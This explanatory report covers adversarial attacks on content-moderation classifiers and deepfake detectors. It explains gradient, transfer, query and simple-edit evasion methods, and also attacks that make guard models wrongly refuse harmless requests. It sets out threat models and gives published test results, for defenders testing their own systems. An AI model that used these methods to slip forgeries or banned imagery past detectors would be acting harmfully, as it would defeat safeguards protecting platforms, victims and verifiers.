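# Adversarial Examples Against Content Moderation and Media Authentication

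## How classifiers check media, and how an adversarial example fools them

A classifier is a trained model that scores an input and compares the score with a threshold to assign a label such as "harmful" or "synthetic". A detector is a classifier that judges from the content alone whether media is synthetic or manipulated. Platforms, newsrooms, banks and courts use classifiers to sort media that their staff could not inspect by hand. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Anyone who wants a forged picture or a banned post to pass has a reason to look for one. Research on adversarial examples began with e-mail spam filters and later extended to image classifiers and detectors.

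A classifier is usually one part of a verification pipeline, the chain of automated checks, human review and display that ends in a verdict on a piece of media. The harm a wrong label does depends on the steps that follow it.

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes the Twitter account of Andrew Walz, a congressional candidate in Rhode Island invented by a 17-year-old high-school student. The account had the blue checkmark that Twitter gave to verified candidates, and its portrait came from a website that generates faces of people who do not exist. A leading detector of the time rated the portrait 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid added a pattern too faint to see, the same detector rated it 99% real. If a platform had run this detector on every upload, the first score might have sent the picture to a moderator, but the second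 would have let it through without human review.

In a newsroom, a person decides what to do with the label. An editor who gets a dramatic photograph from an unknown sender may run it through a detector before she telephones anyone. For her, a false alarm may be worse than a missed fake, because labelling an authentic photograph synthetic can keep a true story from being published. Outsiders can seldom judge how good such tools are. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) that platforms, journalistic organisations and government bodies generally do not disclose their detectors or how they process images beforehand.

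To open an account by phone, a customer of the bank might record a short selfie video in the app. One classifier checks whether the camera filmed a live face, and another compares that face with the photograph on an identity card. If both scores clear their thresholds, the account opens within minutes, perhaps without any employee watching the video.

An attack can get harmful or fake content past a classifier, which is called evasion, or make the classifier flag harmless or authentic content, which is called an induced false positive. The same mathematics describes both attacks.

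### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector outputs a score, usually from 0 (authentic) to 1 (synthetic), and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a label. The threshold affects both the true positive rate, which is the share of fakes the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of authentic items it flags. For example, if three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three authentic photographs score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the fakes and none of the photographs. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third fake but also flags one authentic photograph.

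The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many images a pipeline checks. In one test, Carlini and Farid set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of authentic images, a rate they call high given how rare synthetic images were in ordinary circulation. At that rate, a platform that received a million authentic images a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve. This area, called the ROC AUC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic"), equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real item, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The six scores above make nine pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake has the higher score in eight of them, so the ROC AUC is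 8/9, or about 0.89. An attack can push the ROC AUC below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rate fakes as more authentic than real pictures.

A good ROC AUC does not guarantee accurate labels. Halving all six scores leaves the ROC AUC at 0.89, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches nothing. Mavali and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested UnivFD, a research detector, on a set whose synthetic pictures had all passed as real with human viewers. UnivFD reached a ROC AUC of 0.788, but at a threshold of 0.5 only 57% of its labels were right. This happened without any attack, because the threshold did not suit the pictures. Anyone who buys a detector because of its ROC AUC still has to find a threshold using their own pictures.

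### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters so as to push down a quantity called the loss. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. In the usual version it is the negative logarithm of the probability: a detector that rates a fake 95% fake has a loss of about 0.05 on it, and one that rates the same picture 15% fake has a loss of about 1.9. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to push the loss up:

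maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

In this formula, x is the original image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and x′ is the altered image. The classifier is f, the true label is y, and L is the loss. The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε (epsilon) is the limit the attacker sets on that change. Mavali and colleagues use a common choice, ε = 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value change by up to 8 levels.

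The budget can also limit the number of pixels changed or the sum of the squared changes. For a text filter, the natural limit is the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. All of these limits are indirect measures of whether a person would notice or mind the changes.

Researchers also pose the problem a second way, as a search for the smallest change that flips the label. This is useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but it suits an attacker less well. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) explain that an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole perturbation budget and aims for a confident error. Biggio and Roli (2017), in their survey *Wild Patterns*,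 call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally changed. A pipeline test that stops at the first flipped label therefore understates how far an attacker can drive the score.

### Why tiny changes add up

An invisible change can move a classifier's score from one end of the scale to the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation, which uses only a weighted sum.

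A toy detector multiplies each colour value in an image by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score s into the probability that the image is fake, so a score of 0 means 50%. The images are 224 by 224 pixels, the size Carlini and Farid used, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. The detector gives one synthetic picture a score of +3, or a 95% probability of being fake.

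The attacker now lowers every colour value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.00003, but together the 150,528 changes lower it by about 4.7, to −1.7. The detector now puts the probability of a fake at 15%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.01 (0.00003 times the square root of 150,528).

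| Change to each colour value | Shift in score | New score | Reported chance of fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +3.00 | 95% |
| 8/255 up or down at random | about 0.01 either way | about +3.0 | 95% |
| 1/255 against the weight | −0.59 | +2.41 | 92% |
| 5/255 against the weight | −2.95 | +0.05 | 51% |
| 8/255 against the weight | −4.72 | −1.72 | 15% |

(In a real picture some values already sit at pure black or full brightness and cannot move the whole distance, so the drop would be a little smaller.)

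Goodfellow and colleagues give a general rule that the attack can shift the score by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the attack's advantage over noise increases as images get larger. They also tested the attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their ε was 0.25, far more than 8/255, but the digits stay easy to read at that level because they are almost purely black and white.

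*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that random noise is much less effective than changes designed to fool the network. When random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Designed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

### From spam filters to forensic detectors

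The same arithmetic defeated spam filters years before anyone tried it on photographs. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters a message only if the alteration costs less than getting through is worth. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, then tested filters that add up one weight per word, and found that adding 150 or fewer well-chosen innocent words got half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist such attacks, until Biggio and colleagues evaded several of them in 2013, including detectors of malicious PDF files. The same year, Szegedy and colleagues were studying what image networks had learned when they found that invisible changes could flip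 an image's label. They had expected that the changes would need to be visible, and they coined the term "adversarial examples" for what they found. Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors date the whole field to 2014, which Biggio and Roli set out to correct. Attacks on media forensics followed in 2018, when Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, fooled detectors of blurred, resized and otherwise processed images by changing pixel values by a single level. Carlini and Farid attacked detectors of fully synthetic images two years later.

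### From a weighted sum to a deep network

An attacker can use a deep network's gradient in place of the toy detector's single list of weights. The gradient has one entry per input value, giving how fast the loss rises when that value increases slightly. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so an attacker who has the network can get them with almost no extra work. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input value up or down by ε, according to the sign of its gradient entry. On the toy detector, this single step is the same as the attack in the table.

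On a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so several small steps work better than one large one. Projected gradient descent is the standard form, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it essentially like this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

At step t the attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL at the current image xₜ and keeps only the signs of its entries. Every colour value then moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. Then the cycle repeats. (The method climbs rather than descends here; the name comes from minimising the negative of the loss.)

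Such a climb may not end at the worst possible image. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though a rare and much worse point could still exist. An error rate measured under projected gradient descent is therefore more informative than one measured under a single step.

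Researchers disagree about how much of the toy detector's weakness carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that most of it does, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. They tested a one-step attack that should work well only if a network responds almost linearly. It gave an error rate of 89.4% on one digit-reading network, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They also tested a small network designed to give confident answers only close to patterns it has learned. That network misread more than half of the altered digits too, but its confidence in those errors averaged 1.2%. They did not claim that linearity explains every mistake.

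*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they compute one weighted sum within a small region of inputs and a different one in the next region. If the linear explanation were literally right, an image and its adversarial version would share a region, but the test found that they do not. The network's output also bends more along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, successful changes resembled the original gradient less, and some even pointed against it.

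Other research examines what the changes contain. The toy detector's weights are arbitrary numbers, so a picture of them would look like static. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed from many separate networks for the same image reduces the static and reveals shapes a person can recognise, in one case a frog. Part of an adversarial change may therefore be a faint picture of the wrong answer, although the paper does not rule out other causes.

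Many small coordinated changes still add up in a deep detector, while random ones cancel, and an image offers a great many places to make them. But the fall in the detector's score can't be calculated from its weights with linear arithmetic, so the only way to find out how far the score will fall at 8/255 is to run the attack.

### What the attacker needs to know

Computing the gradient for projected gradient descent requires access to the model. An attack that uses knowledge of the classifier's internal parameters is a white-box attack. It shows roughly the worst that can happen within a given budget, so it is the natural way for operators to test their own systems. An attack without that knowledge is a black-box attack, and there are two main ways to carry one out.

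A transfer attack crafts an adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this effect on digit classifiers. Changes tailored to one small network fooled it every time and also fooled a second network of a different size on 20.3% of the images, while stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. One explanation, based on the linear view, is that models trained for the same task on similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool the other. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, tested transfer between forensic classifiers that differed in their training data alone or in their whole architecture. Gragnaniello and colleagues found that their forensic attacks were much less effective against detectors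 other than the one they had targeted. Still, transfer attacks take little effort. Mavali and colleagues point out that many detectors are free to download, and that the attacker can do all the work offline and submit a single picture to the target.

A query attack uses the target's outputs on many inputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can submit many copies of a picture, each with slightly different random noise, and note which noise lowered the score. A weighted average of those noise patterns approximates the gradient, which the attacker cannot see. Mavali and colleagues allowed 500 queries per image for this type of attack. Labels alone reveal less, but an attacker can still learn from them. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the attacker could send test messages and see only whether the filter blocked them. The attacker first built a message right at the filter's threshold,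 then added one word at a time to see which words changed the filter's decision. With a list built this way, adding 30 words achieved what had taken up to 150 without feedback.

An attacker can also combine the two methods. Biggio and colleagues describe one who collects similar data, uses the target to label it, and trains the substitute on those labels, so that the substitute imitates the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

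Biggio and Roli argue that even a "black-box" attacker knows something about the target. Someone who has never seen the bank's software still knows that it takes in pixels, was trained on faces, and has to tell a live face from a copy, which is enough to choose a substitute model and start the attack.

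## Deciding which attackers to plan for

A threat model is a defender's written account of which attackers to plan for, what each one wants, what access and money each has, and how much visible damage to the picture each can accept. A robustness test means little without a threat model, because a detector that withstands a stranger with a photo editor may fail against an engineer who has downloaded its parameters. A team that prepares only for the engineer may spend its money defending against an attack that never happens.

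*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should describe the whole system and not only the classifier inside it, because real attackers have broader goals than causing a wrong label. For example, a scam ring trying to take money from a bank account gains nothing by fooling the face check if another check freezes the account before the ring can withdraw the money.

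### Aim, access, budget and visible change

Most research on moderation assumes that the attacker wants to evade detection. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead studies attacks that cause false positives in guard models, which are classifiers that screen a user's request before it reaches a chatbot or image generator. The attacker, which might be a competing service, adds a faint perturbation to harmless pictures of pets and landscapes so that the guard model labels them unsafe, then posts them on public image sites. When other people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, the target service refuses those requests, and the attacker never has to contact it.

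Being wrongly flagged can harm a user much more than having one request refused. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that appeals often led only to more AI. No attacker caused these errors, but someone who could cause them on purpose would have a good way to silence a rival.

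An attacker may also want to overload the service. Shi and colleagues contrast their attack with older ones that exhaust computing resources, for example by making a model generate very long answers. In a pipeline with human review, staff time is more likely to be the scarce resource. If twenty reviewers each handle 300 items a day, 6,000 false flags would fill their whole day and delay the review of real cases.

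An attacker's access can range from full knowledge of the model's parameters to only being able to upload content. Some platforms use open-weight guard models, whose parameters anyone can download, so an attacker can run a white-box attack on them without breaking into the platform's systems. If the model is secret, the attacker can prepare a transfer attack on a similar open one. The public interface also matters, especially if it returns scores. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-moderation services of OpenAI and Amazon return confidence scores, and that Google's returns a likelihood on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A platform that buys one of these services can hide the scores from its own users, but an attacker who guesses the vendor can open an account there and read them directly.

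An attacker's budget includes money, time, skill and the number of queries they can make before someone notices. Researchers usually count only queries, which Apruzzese and colleagues show is misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place method.

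How much an attacker can visibly change an image depends on who will look at it. People who trade banned pornography will put up with grain or odd colours, but a forged news photograph has to look untouched. The pictures in Shi and colleagues' scenario have to look ordinary enough that strangers will reuse them.

The attackers in this table are composites, and an operator's own incident records should overrule them.

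| Attacker | Aim | Access | Budget | Tolerable visible change | Test to run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harasser posting sexualised pictures of an ex-partner | Evasion | Upload button; learns only whether the post stays up | An evening and free apps | Large, if the victim stays recognisable | Crops, filters, noise, re-encoding |
| Scam ring opening bank accounts with fake faces | Evasion | The bank's app, many identities, perhaps a trial copy of the vendor's software | Weeks of paid work, if each account earns enough | Small where an employee may look | Repeated attempts, then transfer attacks |
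| State operation discrediting a genuine video | Induced false positive | Public detectors, open models, possibly stolen parameters | Months of specialist work | Almost none, since journalists will examine the file | White-box attack |
| Rival of an image-editing service | Induced false positive | The same open-weight guard model that the service runs | One engineer for some days | Almost none | White-box attack on harmless pictures |
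| Group trying to swamp the reviewers | Overloading | Upload button, many throwaway accounts | Simple scripts | Large | Bulk uploads that score just above the threshold |

A state operation might pass off its own forgeries as genuine while also casting doubt on real footage. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, uses the term "reversal attack" for an attack that inverts the signals of authenticity in either direction. The report mainly covers signatures and watermarks, but a newsroom that relies on a detector faces the same problem.

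### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

Most attacks in the research literature are optimised perturbations, but people who run moderation systems have long doubted that offenders use them. Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a seminar in July 2022 where industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess". They then searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

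They also obtained data from a security company's working deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Later papers have stretched this result in both directions. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites over 9,000 phishing sites that "evaded a commercial detector" as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, but the original presentation describes pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder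 using gradients. That claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, so it is not an independent finding. The paper also argues that outsiders cannot query an intrusion detector, but this does not apply to a platform that accepts uploads from anyone.

The phishing sample also excludes any page that produced the kind of confident error Biggio and colleagues recommend aiming for. Such a page would have passed as harmless, and the experts would never have examined it. The case study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks trouble a modern detector, but much weaker evidence of how often refined ones succeed.

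A stronger argument is that attackers take the easiest route to their goal, and simple edits often work. Alecci and colleagues tried seven, such as blurring, adding noise and inverting the colours, on three commercial services, with no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of the target. Inverting the colours alone turned 44% of Amazon's "unsafe" verdicts on pornographic pictures into "safe", compared with 8% of OpenAI's and 6% of Google's. Someone who did this to a hundred blocked pictures would get about six past even Google's service, with very little effort.

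A layered system makes the computed attack even less attractive. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has early layers that block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the deep network at the bottom. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

Researchers on the other side of the dispute think that computing a perturbation now takes little more effort than editing by hand. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary projected gradient descent on freely available image models, using a transfer technique proposed in 2016. The altered images fooled commercial chatbots and moderation tools whose internals the researchers did not know. Two commercial nudity detectors flagged none of their 100 altered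 versions of explicit pictures. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can test variants on a private account and publish only one that works, so even a modest success rate per attempt may be enough.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues has limitations that matter for planning. They chose the pictures by hand, and the attack was less effective on pictures with prominent text. For photographs of medicine boxes, they had to raise the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 32/255. They acknowledge that an attentive viewer may notice even the smaller changes at high resolution. They also say only that such attacks might start to happen "in the wild".

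Ready-made tools could let people without expertise carry out these attacks. *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk*, from the University of Texas at San Antonio, describes Glaze and NightShade, which artists use to add invisible changes to their pictures to hinder AI training on them. The artists are protecting their work, not trying to evade a moderation filter, but they show that people with no background in machine learning will use perturbations once somebody packages them. Security testers already have packaged evasion tests. One vendor, Dreadnode, says in its documentation that a classifier is exposed if its label flips after a tiny change and few queries.

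Techniques also spread by word of mouth. The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes a project led by Kevin Butler on how people use internet forums to share the resources and knowledge for making such images. If a working evasion tool appeared on a forum like these, every member could use one skilled person's work. AI agents that write and run code could reduce the effort further. Shi and colleagues, for example, have published their source code, and an agent could do much of the installation and tuning. This forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence that offenders have used agents this way.

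The objection that "real attackers don't compute gradients" also rules out fewer attacks than it seems to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up this objection and models an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Such an attacker is still optimising against the classifier, so hiding the gradients only slows the search.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how much visible change attackers can accept. The harasser has no reason to compute a perturbation if a phone app's filter works. The forger of a news photograph and the rival whose pet pictures must circulate among strangers can't make obvious changes such as inverting the colours, so an optimised perturbation may be their only practical choice. Every operator should therefore test simple edits first. Operators whose likely attackers need a clean-looking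 picture should also test transfer attacks, even if no one has yet caught an offender using them.

### Reported cases from 2025 and 2026

404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes the best-known recent case, which is sometimes easy to mistake for an adversarial attack. People posted slightly altered, nonconsensual pictures of celebrities on X. They typically took a real photograph, such as one of an actor on a red carpet, and used AI to make her dress more revealing or change her body or pose. One target, the actor Xochitl Gomez, published some of the fakes beside the originals. Paid accounts that rely on engagement posted most of the fakes, which drew millions of views. Some carried the watermark of Grok, X's AI system.

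The edits in these pictures change what a viewer believes about the person. 404 Media found the edits hard for people to spot, but did not report any computed perturbation or test of a filter. Many of the pictures contain no nudity, so a nudity filter that passed them could have been working as designed. The report also describes X as uninterested in moderating the pictures, so the fact that they stayed up does not show that they evaded a classifier.

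Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, found the same business in November with invented tabloid stories. One account posted a picture of the singer Miley Cyrus made by replacing the face in a photograph of Lena Dunham. A reverse-image search found the original, so the edit had not defeated even an ordinary search tool.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted more than 25,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms during 2025 for apps that undress people in photographs. At least 9,156 of them, for 11 different tools, had run since 10 September. That is a large failure of advertising review, but the count does not establish the cause. The advertisers may have fooled a classifier, the classifier may not have been built to detect such apps, or staff may have let the advertisements through.

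An older article, Fortune (2024), makes the clearest claim of evasion. It reported that people were stealing a model's videos, swapping in another face and reposting them, and that slight alterations made stolen images hard to detect automatically. Even these alterations were ordinary edits.

### The missing evidence

Platforms know far more about evasion than they publish. When error rates do become public, it may be through a leak. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that an error figure for Meta's terrorism filter came out in documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Researchers who report a weakness may learn nothing in return. Zhang and colleagues disclosed their attack to xAI, which operates Grok, in February 2026 and offered a two-month embargo, but got no response. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by answering the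 question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They want companies to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses in their systems and to release outlines of how those systems fit together.

Publishing incident data would not by itself fill the gap, because a successful evasion seldom leaves a trace. The filter records the upload as harmless, and nobody looks at it again unless a user complains. The data probably overrepresent simple edits because they are easier to recognise. A moderator who sees a picture in inverted colours can guess why someone inverted it, while a perturbation of 8/255 may look like ordinary compression. If an incident database contains no computed attacks, they may be rare, or they may be working unnoticed.

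An operator can learn more by having people check a random sample of what the classifier accepted, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers check 3,000 accepted uploads and find no evasion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the usual 95% limit, roughly three divided by the sample size). On a platform that accepts a million pictures a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 successful evasions daily. The audit suits a nudity filter because reviewers can still see the content that the attack hides from the classifier. It works much less well for a detector of synthetic images because reviewers may also be unable to tell a good fake from a photograph.

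## Testing a detector of synthetic images and video

An operator who wants to know how easily an attacker could fool a detector of synthetic media has to attack pictures of known origin and count the detector's errors. This takes five measurements, made in order because each is hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

| Step | What the tester does | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Scores unaltered authentic and synthetic pictures, the fakes from several generators | How many errors occur with no attacker |
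| White-box attack | Runs projected gradient descent on the detector itself | Roughly the worst case, such as after a leak of the parameters |
| Transfer attack | Prepares pictures on other detectors, then submits each one once | How much protection the model's secrecy gives |
| Query attack | Lets the attack learn from the detector's answers, up to a fixed number | How much the public interface gives away |
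| Platform processing | Compresses and resizes all the pictures, attacked or not, and scores them again | Whether attacks survive an upload, and how much harm the upload does alone |

The white-box step also tests the attack software. If an attack with full access barely lowers the score of an ordinary detector, the most likely explanation is a bug or too few iterations, and transfer results from the same software will be worthless too. The gap between the white-box and transfer results shows how much more effective attacks would become if the detector leaked. An operator that rents its detector cannot run the white-box step and has to ask the vendor for the result.

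Each attack needs two runs, one for evasion and one for induced false positives, because the two error rates can be very different.

### The attacks of 2020 and 2021

Carlini and Farid attacked a detector trained on images from one generator that also recognised images from ten others, with a ROC AUC of about 0.95. Their white-box attack could change each colour value by at most one level out of 255, which amounts to flipping its lowest bit. When the attack could flip the lowest bit of every pixel, the ROC AUC fell to 0.0005, meaning that a fake outscored an authentic picture in about one comparison in 2,000. Flipping bits in 1% of the pixels made the detector classify half the fakes as authentic.

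Carlini and Farid made one visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels that an attacker could paste into the corner of any fake without a separate computation for each picture. The patch lowered the detector's ROC AUC to 0.085.

For the black-box test, they trained a smaller detector, attacked it, and submitted the resulting images to the original detector. The substitute was less accurate, with a ROC AUC of 0.85, but the images made to fool it lowered the original's ROC AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, reported similar results for two other networks. White-box attacks reduced accuracy on fakes to 0% in nearly every case, and black-box attacks reduced it to below 27%.

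Carlini and Farid also investigated why their target was so fragile. Fooling it took a perturbation about ten times smaller than fooling an ordinary object classifier does. When they averaged the perturbations from 2,000 images, they found a regular grid that lined up with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the training images contained JPEG traces that the detector had learned to rely on. A tester who has completed the white-box step can repeat this check with little extra work. A grid in the average suggests that the detector responds partly to how someone saved the file.

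Some attackers can evade a detector without perturbing an image. The student who invented a congressional candidate, for example, could have used any convincing face. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading different ones will get one through after ten tries on average. Operators should therefore use the detection rate on unperturbed fakes to work out how many attempts an attacker would need on average.

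Later work attacked video detectors, many of which found the face in each frame, cropped it and classified the frames one by one. In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2021), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego perturbed the face in every frame. While computing each perturbation, they applied random blurring, shifting and rescaling so that it would survive video compression. With full access to the detector, they fooled it on more than 99% of uncompressed videos and about 85% of compressed ones. With access only to the detector's outputs, they fooled it on about 86% of uncompressed videos and 78% of compressed ones.

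These figures apply to detectors that judge single frames, and a detector that follows movement across frames would need its own test. The result for a clip also depends on how the pipeline combines the frame scores. Suppose a clip has 300 frames and the attack fails on 1% of them. If the pipeline averages the scores, the fake passes. If it flags any clip with a single suspicious frame, and errors are independent across frames, only about 5% of fakes pass. However, the same rule would flag about 26% of authentic clips if the false alarm rate were just 0.1% per frame. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so real errors will cluster, which means that more fakes will pass and fewer authentic clips will be flagged than these figures suggest. A video test should therefore score whole clips, after compression, with the rule that the pipeline uses.

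### Four detectors and five attacks

The larger studies since then have tested still images, mostly from diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Mavali and colleagues tested four research detectors. Two, UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP, use features from CLIP, a large general-purpose image network. The other two, Corvi and DRCT-ConvB, are convolutional networks, which depend more on fine texture. All four were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

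In the clean baseline, Corvi reached a perfect ROC AUC of 1.0 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.523 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, the next major version of the same generator. At a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.2%. Testing only on the generator in the training data would have missed this weakness.

For the attacks, Mavali and colleagues took 500 pictures from each of three collections, 1,500 in all, half of them authentic. The fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, from GPT-4o and from Chameleon, the set that had fooled human viewers. Every attack had the usual budget of 8/255:

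- The single-substitute attack runs projected gradient descent on one other detector.
- The ensemble attack combines the gradients of all three detectors other than the target.
- The diverse-input attack does the same but randomly resizes the picture at most steps, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions.
- The universal attack computes one pattern to add to any fake and another to add to any authentic picture.
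- The query attack uses only the target's answers, with at most 500 queries per picture.

They then repeated the measurements after two levels of simulated platform processing. Medium degradation shrinks the picture to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50. High degradation blurs it, halves its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise. The table gives the average ROC AUC of the four detectors on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 set.

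| Attack | No degradation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.708 |
| Query | 0.797 | 0.749 | 0.594 |
| Single substitute | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| Universal | 0.469 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Ensemble | 0.234 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| Diverse input | 0.041 | 0.113 | 0.478 |

The diverse-input attack was the strongest by a wide margin, and medium degradation hardly weakened it. Mavali and colleagues think it held up because it already includes resizing, so its perturbations are developed on processed images. It was even more effective on the other two collections, with average ROC AUCs of 0.003 for Chameleon and 0.015 for GPT-4o.

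At high degradation, the attacked detectors do little better than guessing, but the degradation alone accounts for more than half of the drop in performance. Without any attack, the average falls from 0.980 to 0.708, and DRCT-ConvB falls to 0.403. A tester who degraded only the attacked images would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the attack.

When the attacker used a single substitute detector, the attack's success depended heavily on which one it was. Perturbations made on DRCT-CLIP, which uses the same CLIP network as UnivFD, reduced UnivFD's score from 0.959 to 0.159. Perturbations made on DRCT-ConvB reduced it only to 0.768. A platform that builds its detector on a popular public network therefore makes it easier for attackers to choose an effective substitute.

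These figures overstate a forger's chances in two ways. Mavali and colleagues altered authentic pictures as well as fakes, so the two groups' scores moved towards each other and then crossed. A forger who can alter only the fakes would lower the ROC AUC by less. The four detectors were also trained on images from the same generator, so attacks probably transfer between them more easily than they would to a platform's private model. Each gradient estimate used 50 queries, so the limit of 500 allowed only about ten estimates, and the query result is little evidence of what an attacker could do with more queries.

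The diverse-input attack was the strongest and also left the most visible traces. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of visible change, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.871 for the diverse-input attack and 0.921 for the ensemble attack, although both had the same budget, ε. Testers should compare attacks at equal visible damage as well as at equal ε.

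### When authentic pictures fail first

Mavali and colleagues then tested Hive, a commercial detector whose internals they did not know. They prepared diverse-input attacks on all four research detectors and submitted the pictures through Hive's free web page. Usage limits kept the sample to about 200 pictures, half of them authentic.

| Share labelled correctly by Hive | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
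|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic pictures | 99% | 61% | 52% |
| Synthetic pictures | 96% | 88% | 84% |

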